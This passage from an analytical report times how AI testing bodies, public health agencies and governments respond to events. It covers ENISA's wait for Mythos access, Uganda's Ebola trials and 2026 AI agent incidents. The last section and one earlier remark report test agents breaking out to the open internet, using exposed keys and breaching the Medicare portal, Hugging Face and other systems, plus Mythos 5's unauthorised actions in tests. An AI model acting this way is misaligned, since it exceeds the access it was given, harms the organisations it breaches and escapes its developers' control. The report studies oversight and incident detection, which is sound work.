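| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | 156 |

Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the parliamentary hearing in May that her staff's own analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. Her staff must have relied on what others had published. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to deal with a major crisis. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading OpenAI's talks with the Commission, made the company's offer of access. The Commission had not legally demanded it, and could not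 have enforced such a demand for nearly three more months.

The date ENISA first got access is less certain than the date the Commission announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. At about that time, an ENISA official said the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access but did not say when it began, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that testing had begun only recently. ENISA therefore waited between 56 and 156 days after the April announcement, and probably close to 156.

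The 156 days also cannot be compared directly with Britain's six. They run from the announcement of Mythos Preview to tests of Mythos 5, a successor that Anthropic described in a system card (a published account of a model's abilities and risks) on 9 June. Counted from that date, ENISA waited at most 93 days. The British count ends when UK AISI published results, while the European count ends when officials confirmed that testing was under way. Anthropic also limited ENISA's access to defensive use, so the agency may never run the kind of simulated attack that UK AISI ran.

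### Access as a rival explanation

A response time of this kind has two parts. Let *A* be the wait from the announcement until the testers have the model, and *W* the time they then need to produce results. The response time is

*T* = *A* + *W*

For UK AISI, *A* was zero or negative and *W* was between six and 48 days. For ENISA, *A* was between 56 and 156 days, and *W* had not ended when the Commission made its statement. Trained staff and ready-made tests shorten *W*. Almost all of the recorded gap between Britain and the EU is in *A*, which depends on whether a developer agrees to share its model. Standing capacity can explain the gap only if it also made Anthropic more willing to share, or made sharing easier to arrange.

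Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. It first gave access to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations that it did not name. When it wanted to add about 70 more, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Press reports gave a shortage of computing power as one reason, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". The objection concerned companies, and nobody reported that Washington had specifically blocked ENISA. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic lets Claude Mythos spread its Glasswings*.

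The best evidence comes from following the same two bodies across several models, since neither changed much over the summer.

| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Published results on 13 April | Had no active access in early June |
| Mythos 5, described 9 June | Tested it before September | Testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, launched 1 September | Had no access before release | Had no access in September |
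| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September | Tested it before release | Had access within about a week |

ENISA waited about a week for GPT-6 Astra and up to five months for Mythos. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute that same week. Both contrasts suggest that access depended on the developer's decision. The ENISA contrast is less clear, because by September the agency had spent three months arranging secure access and the Commission had gained its legal powers, which may have shortened the wait for OpenAI's model. The Commission has not said whether pressure on Anthropic made a difference, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

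Supporters of standing capacity can reply that developers share models with testers who have proved useful. The Decoder made this case in April, noting that UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but had struggled to fill senior posts and match private salaries. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that Anthropic had already given government researchers models at several stages of development and had changed its defences because of what they found. Few companies would do this for a body whose results were not useful. UK AISI even tested Mythos 5 after Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations.

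The period after Anthropic's offer also gives the reply some support. Of the 156 days, 52 passed before the San Francisco meeting and 104 after it. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the priority was now to agree terms and set up a framework that guaranteed secure access on the European side. A body with a secure facility and standard terms could have skipped some of that work. But the two sides also argued for months about the scope of access, and the American order interrupted the talks in June. There is no public breakdown of the 104 days by cause. The Commission is building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could shorten this part of the wait next time.

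The reply does not explain why Anthropic left UK AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, when the institute had a longer record than in April. The company gave no public reason. It may have wanted to limit outside testing after UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, in which case the institute lost access because it was good at finding problems. British officials suspected American protectionism. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Politico reporting summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that Washington had withdrawn the request by 11 October. UK AISI's staff and tests played no part in the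 request or its withdrawal.

European regulation is a less likely cause of the delay. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026, found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. Data protection law was the main regulatory reason. But in the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached either market late. The only differences were in models that companies limited to selected users, such as Mythos, and the study suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

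A proven record probably helped UK AISI get Mythos early in April, and the lack of secure access arrangements probably delayed ENISA by some weeks after the offer. Neither effect was large enough to guarantee access. Two institutions and four models are too few to estimate the size of either effect, and Britain's closer security ties with Washington could have produced the same pattern in April.

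### GPT-5.5, which anyone could use

UK AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 17 days after the Mythos results. It used its existing ranges and set of 95 narrow cyber tasks, which have four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, and did so in three of ten attempts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

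The second test shows that UK AISI could repeat the first, since it placed a rival company's model on the same scale within weeks. The result also shows that Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back gave defenders at most 23 days before a model of similar skill was on the market. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary attacker could do with it.

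GPT-5.5 is a better test of capacity than Mythos because Anthropic's choice of partners did not limit access to it. From 30 April at the latest, any European agency could have paid for the model and run its own tests, with the safeguards on. None seems to have published results comparable to UK AISI's. This is only weak evidence that the EU lacked testers as well as access, because an agency may have tested the model privately, and nobody had told ENISA to publish such assessments.

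### What defenders did with the warning

The British government's main public response was an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), from the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis. They wrote that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, sign up for a free service that warns of possible attacks, and get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, runs the warning service.

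Ministers had asked for almost the same things before Mythos became public. *Cybersecurity* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament from October 2025, described a government letter to the heads of the largest companies that also recommended board attention, Cyber Essentials and the warning service. UK AISI's test gave ministers a new reason to repeat the advice, but they could probably have done so without it, since Anthropic had already announced that its model was dangerous. The European Central Bank called euro-area banks together to discuss Mythos before any EU body had tested it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

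Another part of the warning may have been ready earlier. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In February, UK AISI had estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If the ministers' figure came from that estimate, standing capacity had given the government the substance of it at least six weeks before it wrote to anyone. The government still did not send the letter until after Anthropic's announcement.

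The technology trade association techUK passed the warning on the next day in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), and Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about it the following week. But there appears to be no public evidence that any organisation changed its defences because of the letter or UK AISI's results. An increase in new Cyber Essentials certificates would not be enough to show an effect, because adoption among larger companies had already risen from 23% to 30% before the letter, according to the UK government. An interrupted time series of new certificates that allowed for this earlier rise could help show whether the letter made a difference.

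The NCSC was still recommending the same basic measures in December, when it responded to the Zero Energy results. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, urged organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to fix flaws within hours instead of days. He admitted that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

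## How disease outbreaks are timed, and Uganda's Ebola outbreaks of 2022 and 2025

Public health agencies were timing their responses long before any government had an AI testing body, and they have hundreds of outbreaks to measure, compared with four AI models. They have also had to settle questions that the timing of CAISI and ENISA left open, such as when an event begins and who records the date.

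### The 7-1-7 target

In *7-1-7*, Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed a single target for every country, which is to identify each suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, report it and start investigating within one more day, and respond effectively within a further seven. They objected that existing measures scored the parts of a health system, such as its laboratories, but overlooked things that are harder to score, such as how quickly money reaches a team in the field. Speed depends on all the parts working together. They also wanted to give governments a simple measure of progress, because the lack of one is part of why governments are reluctant to fund preparedness. HIV campaigners had such a measure in the share of infected people who knew their status, received treatment and had the virus under control.

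An effective response is hard to date, so the 7-1-7 target now ends with a checklist. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the four dates that officials record.

| Date | How officials fix it |
|---|---|
| Emergence | For a disease always present in the country, the day cases rose above a preset level. For any other disease, the day the first known patient's symptoms began. For other events, such as a poisoning, the day the event met the national criteria for reporting |
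| Detection | The day anyone first recorded the event, in any system |
| Notification | The day a public health authority responsible for action first received a report |
| Early response complete | The day responders completed the last of seven actions |

The seven actions are to start an investigation, analyse the cases and assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin proper treatment and infection control in health facilities, begin countermeasures in affected communities, begin informing the public, and set up a way to coordinate the work. Most of these count as complete once they have begun, so a country can meet the target while the outbreak is still growing.

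The first seven days match the detection interval of an AI response, and the last seven combine assessment, decision and action. The single day in between is for whoever noticed the outbreak to report it to an authority that can act on it. Reporting needs its own limit because a clinic may record a strange illness and tell nobody. The target is less informative about decisions. If a minister took five days to act on a laboratory result, the record would show only that the response finished late, unless someone compared the dates of the separate actions.

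The date of emergence is the hardest to establish because people rarely notice an outbreak on the day it starts. Officials work it out later, for instance by asking the first patients when they fell ill.

The officials who handled the outbreak usually supply the dates. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* used a form at a Ugandan border crossing with space beside each date for a short note, including how officials determined the date. These notes let outsiders distinguish dates taken from hospital records from guesses. Officials also list bottlenecks (conditions that delayed them) and enablers (conditions that helped).

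### Forty-one events in five countries

Bochner's team worked with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, who rebuilt the timelines of 41 events from 2018 to 2022 using situation reports and earlier reviews. The officials asked responders to fill the gaps and checked the results at a one-day workshop in each country.

| Type of event | Events | Median days to detect | Median days from notification to complete early response | Events that met all three targets |
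|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles | 10 | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and ticks | 5 | 38 | 4 | 1 |
| Other events, such as chemical poisoning | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The countries met the detection target in 22 events, the notification target in 29 and the early response target in 20, but they met all three in only 11. Responders took at least one action within a day of notification in 33 events. The median time was zero days to the first action and eight days to complete every action. A country that stopped the clock at the first action would look almost perfect, as England's ambulance service did when a motorbike's arrival could stop the clock.

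The mix of diseases also affects response times. Suppose a country handles mostly measles and polio one year and mostly Lassa fever the next. If its times matched the medians above, its early response would shorten from 31 days to three even if nobody had become better at the job. An evaluator should therefore compare times only between events of the same type.

A government can use the list of bottlenecks to see where it lost time. Workshop participants described 129 bottlenecks in their own words. The researchers sorted these into 26 categories and recorded whether each arose in a clinic or community, in a district or state office, or in national government. Of the 41 bottlenecks that slowed detection, 25 arose in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The most common cause of a slow response was a lack of money or other resources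 that responders could use immediately. The usual scoring of how prepared a country is leaves out some problems, such as armed conflict.

Nigeria has tried to remove the funding bottleneck. Bochner and colleagues cite a study by Dada and colleagues (2022), in which the median time to respond fell from six days to two after the country set up a revolving fund for investigating outbreaks. The fund is a very simple form of standing capacity. Because it mainly affects one interval, the result is easier to believe than a fall in the total time would be. An evaluator could check for other causes by seeing whether detection, which the fund does not pay for, also sped up.

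The 41 events probably make the five countries' performance look better than it was. Officials chose which events to include, could use only those with complete dates for emergence, detection and notification, and judged their own work. When the date of one of the seven actions was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which makes the response look shorter if the missing action came last. Nobody had yet checked whether two groups of officials would give the same outbreak the same dates, or whether quicker responses were associated with fewer deaths. Bochner and colleagues listed both as future work. Bochner had also co-written the original proposal.

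The target has since become more influential. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand in 2024 and 2025, notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) included the target in its new programme of work. The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness, uses it in its results framework. Officials who date their own outbreaks now have more reason to choose dates that make their responses look faster.

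Other researchers have studied how officials adopted the target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection* covers Liberia from January 2024 to June 2025, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* covers Cambodia from January 2023 to July 2025. Such studies can show whether officials manage to use the target. To show that using it made them faster, researchers would also need timings of earlier outbreaks, measured by the same rules.

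### Faster detection since 1996, and who can take the credit

A much longer series exists for detection alone. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, reviewed all of WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* from 1996 to 2009. For the 281 outbreaks they kept, they estimated when each started, when it was discovered and when the public heard about it.

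They measured the trend with Cox regression, a method that works with the chance of an event on each successive day. Let *h*(*t*) be the chance that somebody discovers, on a given day, an outbreak that has gone unnoticed for *t* days. For an outbreak that began *y* years into the series, their estimate amounts to

*h*(*t*) = *h₀*(*t*) × 1.073^*y*

where *h₀*(*t*) is the same chance at the start of the series. The daily chance of discovery thus rose by 7.3% a year, and the daily chance of a public announcement by 6.2%. Timothy Brewer, one of the researchers, gave the plainer version in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*. The median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008. If the daily chance stayed constant over the life of an outbreak, the formula would predict about 13.

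Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added 66 outbreaks from 2010 to 2014. From 1996 to 2014, the chance that an outbreak would be discovered on a given day rose by 5.5% a year, while the chance that it would be communicated to the public rose by only 2.5% a year. They suggested that the easy gains from digital technology had run out and that further progress would need better local health systems.

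WHO's revised International Health Regulations were the obvious institution to credit. They took effect on 15 June 2007 and required governments to strengthen their surveillance. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after that date and found that the daily chance of discovery was 1.84 times as high afterwards. If that chance is constant during an outbreak, the average delay fell by 46%, not the 84% they reported. This is still a large improvement, and from this comparison alone an evaluator could have reported that the regulations nearly halved the time to discovery.

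Kluberg and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 15 June of every other year as the dividing line. The difference was largest for 2005, two years before the regulations took effect, with a ratio of 2.01. Governments agreed the new rules in 2005 and may have begun preparing at once, but the margins of error for 2005 and 2007 overlap too widely to tell whether this explains the result. When a series improves steadily, almost any date near the middle will separate a slower half from a faster one. An evaluator of an AI testing body can run the same check using a false opening date a year or two before the true one. If the false date produces as large an improvement as the true one, the comparison is not evidence that the body caused the improvement.

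Several other possible causes occurred in the same years. The SARS epidemic of 2003, first reported more than two months after the first cases, frightened governments into improving their surveillance, and bird flu followed. TIME magazine's report on the 2010 results also cited the outbreak alert network that WHO set up in 2000. Adhiambo, in SciDev.Net, mentioned the rapid expansion of the internet. Kluberg and colleagues added rising living standards and the growth of online disease-reporting services. Most of these changes reached many countries at about the same time, so no comparable group of countries was unaffected.

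Part of the improvement may come from changes in the records. The researchers used the earliest discovery date they could find in a long list of sources, including three online reporting services. As those services grew, so did the chance of finding an early report of an outbreak. The location of outbreaks also shifted from year to year. The median time to discovery was 27 days in Africa and five in WHO's Western Pacific region, so a year with many outbreaks in the Western Pacific would lower the global figure.

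*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers a shorter and more recent period, with 296 outbreaks reported from 2017 to 2019. The median time until national authorities learned of an outbreak fell from 14 days to four, but the median time from then until they told WHO rose from one day to four. Countries may have needed longer to be sure of outbreaks that they had caught earlier, in which case part of the delay moved from the first interval to the second.

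The same series shows how censoring can mislead. The median time until an outbreak ended fell from 131 days for outbreaks that began in 2017 to 45 for those that began in 2019. But the study closed on 31 December 2019, when 29 outbreaks were still going, and an outbreak that started that October could have an end date only if it was short. The regression, which allows for unfinished outbreaks, found no improvement. Outbreaks that began in 2019 ended at an estimated 0.94 times the 2017 rate, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.43. The researchers also had the dates they needed to time detection for 73% of the 2017 outbreaks but only 54% of the 2019 ones, so the fall in detection time from 14 days to four is less certain than it looks.

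WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to help countries detect and respond to such events. Impouma and colleagues, several of whom worked for WHO, named the programme and help from donors as possible causes of the faster detection. Their series begins after the programme did, so it has no earlier years for comparison.

Brewer also told MDedge that there was no evidence that faster detection had improved outcomes, although it seemed intuitively likely. The 2009 flu pandemic shows why the link is hard to establish. According to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, laboratories could have tested the first Californian samples a week sooner, which might have brought the global alert forward to about 18 April. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States, and containment was unlikely.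 The analysis concluded that better surveillance had probably sped up recognition of the pandemic, but that nobody could say by how much.

### A vaccine trial that came too late, and one that began in four days

Uganda declared outbreaks of Sudan virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, on 20 September 2022 and 30 January 2025. No licensed vaccine against Sudan virus existed in either year, so each outbreak was a chance to test a candidate.

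Such trials need an active outbreak. In a ring vaccination trial, staff find and vaccinate a ring of people made up of each confirmed patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes how researchers did this in West Africa during the 2014–2016 epidemic. They randomly assigned some rings to immediate vaccination and others to vaccination 21 days later, then compared how many people fell ill. If the virus has stopped spreading, nobody in either group falls ill and the trial can't show whether the vaccine protects people. Other trials in that epidemic were not ready to start until transmission was already waning.

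Uganda's 2022 trial also enrolled no one. WHO and the health ministry prepared a ring trial, but a WHO working group did not choose the three candidate vaccines until November, at least 42 days after the declaration. The trial team obtained ethical and regulatory approval, trained staff and had doses shipped into the country, but the outbreak ended before anyone could take part. The time from declaration to first participant is therefore censored, and known only to be longer than the outbreak.

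In 2025 the trial enrolled its first participant on 3 February, four days after the declaration. Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus*, give the timetable:

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0, 30 January | Uganda declares the outbreak, and the trial team calls up staff it had trained in 2022 |
| 1 | Staff take refresher training, and ethics and regulatory bodies clear the trial |
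| 2 | The team sets up cold storage for the vaccine, rehearses the trial and sends staff into the field |
| 3 | The team collects the vaccine from the National Medical Stores, and more staff leave for the field |
| 4, 3 February | The first participant enrols |

Nearly everything the team used was left over from 2022. The vaccine had been stored at the National Medical Stores and in the team's own 2,434-litre cold store, and the manufacturer helped check the temperature logs to confirm it was still sound. The team had kept the approved protocol up to date, so the ethics and regulatory bodies were reviewing a document they already knew. Up to 100 staff went out in six teams. The sponsors had agreed that Makerere University Lung Institute, which ran the trial, could spend its own money until theirs arrived.

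The case also shows why partial preparation can save nothing. The team could work on several things at once, so the time to the first participant was at least as long as the slowest of them:

*T* ≥ max(*V*, *P*, *S*, *M*)

Here *V* is the wait for a vaccine, *P* for permission, *S* for trained staff and *M* for money. In 2022 the team had permission and staff but ran no trial, probably because the vaccine came too late. If the team had kept everything except the doses, it would have had to wait for a shipment in 2025 before refresher training and a quick approval did much good.

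An AI testing body similarly depends on access to the model, as ENISA's wait for Mythos showed. Uganda had secured access to the vaccine in advance by storing it in the country. A government cannot store a model that does not exist yet, so the closest substitute is an agreement that guarantees access once the model exists.

### How much of the difference preparation explains

The preparations were not all that had changed between the two outbreaks.

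| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 164 cases and 77 deaths in nine districts | Nine confirmed cases, one of them fatal, by day 13 |
| Early spread | 74 cases in five districts by day 22 | More than 260 contacts under monitoring by day 13 |
| Leading vaccine candidate | Chosen during the outbreak | Chosen in 2022, with a first safety trial in people in 2023 and 2024 |
| Doses | Arrived during the outbreak | Already in the country |

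The state of the vaccine matters most. *Achievements and Challenges in Therapy and Vaccines Development of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers* reports that the candidate WHO ranked first in 2022, originally developed by the drug company Merck, protected every vaccinated animal in laboratory tests. A single dose was safe and well tolerated in the human trial that followed. In January 2025 a regulator could therefore use human data that did not exist when the 2022 outbreak began, which may have helped the team get its clearance in a day. The safety trial was part of an international research effort, so a country that had kept no staff, protocol or doses could have relied on the same results.

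The 2022 response time is therefore a poor estimate of *T₀*, Uganda's 2025 response time without its preparations. WHO would still have ranked the vaccines, and researchers would have tested the leading one. Somebody would have had to ship doses, write a protocol and train staff, so the trial would have started later than day four, but quite possibly much earlier than it could have in 2022. Comparing the two outbreaks directly would overstate the effect of Uganda's standing capacity by including progress that others had made.

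The size of the outbreak is a less convincing rival explanation. A ministry coping with nine patients can let researchers into its isolation centres more easily than one coping with 74, and that may have saved some hours or days. But outbreak size cannot explain why the vaccine was in a Ugandan cold store, or why the team had trained staff and an approved protocol. The staff and protocol were in place because of the 2022 outbreak, and the team's timetable records the days on which it used them. This sequence is better evidence than the two totals because it identifies the steps that would have taken longer if the team had started from nothing, though not how much longer.

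This account comes from the people who ran the trial, several of whom work for its sponsors, WHO and the health ministry. They had an interest in presenting the four days as a success of preparation. WHO's *Public health round-up* of March 2025 confirms the dates and credits the speed to the government's preparations and a WHO-led research collaboration, but that explanation is not independent either, since WHO sponsored the trial. The round-up also reports that the first patient whom officials identified had fallen ill on 20 or 21 January, nine or ten days before the declaration, so the trial began about two weeks after the outbreak did. Keeping a vaccine in storage does not shorten those first days, when people infect each other before anyone knows there is an outbreak.

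Starting early also did not guarantee that the trial would show whether the vaccine worked. Only nine patients were confirmed in the first two weeks, so there were few rings to compare, and a successful response would have left even fewer. Researchers would have learned far more about the vaccine from the 2022 outbreak, which had 164 cases, if the trial had been ready. There was still no licensed vaccine against Sudan virus when Muttamba and colleagues published their account in September 2026. The trial's speed may also have helped contain the 2025 outbreak, since its staff traced contacts whom the ministry was looking for, but nobody has measured that effect.

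Two outbreaks in one country cannot separate these causes, and more Sudan virus outbreaks like the last one would not separate them quickly, but an outbreak of a different virus could. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda reported an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another cause of Ebola disease. Uganda's trained staff, cold storage and working relations with regulators would be as useful as before, but the team's protocol and Merck's vaccine were designed for Sudan virus. If a trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine began within days, general capacity would deserve most of the credit for the speed of the 2025 response. If it took months, the doses already in cold storage probably mattered more.

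## How long AI agent incidents went unnoticed and unreported in 2026

When an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools) breaks into someone's computer system, the logs usually record the hour it began, but somebody has to read them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. As far as the public record shows, no government body was the first to notice any of the three main cases.

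### Three incidents and their dates

The first case involved a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The second involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The third involved three organisations that Anthropic's models breached during misconfigured tests. The table counts days from the start of each event.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
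|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| First to notice | OpenAI, by 12 August (day 54) | Hugging Face, by 16 July (day 5) | Unclear |
| Developer knew | By 12 August (day 54) | 19 July (day 8) | By 30 July (day 91 to 120) |
| Developer told the victim | 10 September (day 83) | 20 July (day 9) | Unclear |
| Public knew | 24 September (day 97) | 16 July (day 5) | 30 July (day 91 to 120) |

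Anthropic's dates are the least precise. On 30 July it disclosed that the earliest breach happened in April, so the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Anthropic took less time than that to notice the breach, because it must have spent some of those days investigating.

### From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email

The Medicare delay was 83 days on either the Californian or the Australian calendar. The usual figure of 84, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, comes from starting on the Californian date when the agent got in, 18 June, and stopping on the Australian date of OpenAI's email, 10 September. In Australia, the agent got in between four and five in the morning on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The email arrived at 2.42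 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, when it was still 9 September in California. One day matters little here, but it would be a large error in UK AISI's six days for Mythos or CAISI's seven for Kimi K3.

Two delays make up the 83 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company took up to 54 days to notice it, nearly eight times as long as the 7-1-7 target allows for detecting an outbreak. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company explained the second delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

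OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing only because of the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-August, the review found agent activity at four Australian bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, was the most seriously affected. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and a New South Wales crime statistics tool returned internal settings and logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public. A register could reasonably list these as four incidents or one. Counting four would add three long delays to the data but almost no information, since a single review found them all.

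The Australian government had a chance to notice the breach on the day it happened. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the health institute shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal, which also blocked it repeatedly. Websites routinely block automated visitors, so a blocked request is a weak warning sign, and Services Australia apparently raised no alarm when the agent got through. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

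### Nine days inside the Australian government

The tabled documents allow a much finer timeline from the moment OpenAI's email arrived.

| Date | Time since the email | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 0 | The email reaches an address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 1 day 12 hours | Services Australia's security team sees it during a daily check |
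| Monday 14 September | 4 days | The team starts to check whether the flaw is real |
| Tuesday 15 September, 5.26 p.m. | 5 days 15 hours | With the flaw confirmed, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, is informed |
| Tuesday 15 September, 6 p.m. | 5 days 15 hours | The portal goes offline |
| Saturday 19 September | 9 days | The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |

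Australia took less than six days to close the portal, about 6% of the time since the agent had got in. Some of that time was avoidable, because the email sat unread for a day and a half and a weekend passed between when staff first looked at it and when they first tested the flaw. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Giving AI developers a named official to phone would have cost almost nothing and might have saved two or three days.

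Australia's AI Safety Institute, launched early in 2026, had no part in closing the portal. On 19 September a representative of Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, whether his agency had involved the institute. He said it had not, because his staff had concentrated on verifying and limiting the breach and searching for further damage. The representative suggested contacting the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". By then the portal had been offline for four days.

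Services Australia relied on other standing capacity. It had a security operations centre staffed around the clock and testers who could confirm the flaw, and it could call on ASD. This is a fair division of labour, since closing a hole in a web server takes no knowledge of the AI that found it. The institute would have been more useful finding out whether the same model had reached other Australian systems, but OpenAI had answered that question a month earlier, at least for the systems its review covered.

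The end of the response is harder to date than the start. Officials initially rated the breach as low impact, and a written briefing to the minister on 18 September said it had no regulatory implications. Six days later, the prime minister's announcement made international news. The same officials worried that OpenAI would go public first, and McDonald planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The disclosure date of 24 September therefore reflects the government's preferences as well as OpenAI's slowness. On 10 November, 144 days after the breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into it.

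### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its own part on 21 July. OpenAI detected the activity three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, which may have helped OpenAI know where to look. The FBI declined to comment on the case, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

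Eight days from attack to detection is quick compared with the Medicare case, but the delay could be counted from much earlier. By 26 May the models OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet, which they were not supposed to do, and an internal team saw it happen. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) quotes the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

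The 54 days from 26 May to 19 July match the upper limit in the Medicare case, but the delay had a different cause. In June, nobody at OpenAI saw what the agent was doing. In May, somebody did, but the company did not consider it serious enough to stop the tests that led to the July attack. In the terms used for outbreaks and model tests, OpenAI detected the problem but failed at assessment. Better monitoring would not have helped much in May if staff had judged the alarm the same way.

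One reasonable objection to counting from May is that OpenAI said some of what the models did that month, including finding Hugging Face login details, appeared unrelated to the later breach. An evaluator who counts from May is therefore timing OpenAI's response to a containment failure, while one who counts from 11 July is timing its response to an attack. Both times are worth recording under separate names.

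### What reporting deadlines can shorten

Three sets of rules require or ask developers to report serious AI incidents within a fixed time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies now, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. The last column applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, as if the rule had covered it and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August.

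| Rule | Deadline for the developer | OpenAI's last day to report | Days saved out of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | 27 August | 14 |
| New York | 72 hours after concluding that an incident has occurred | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code of practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 17 August | 24 |

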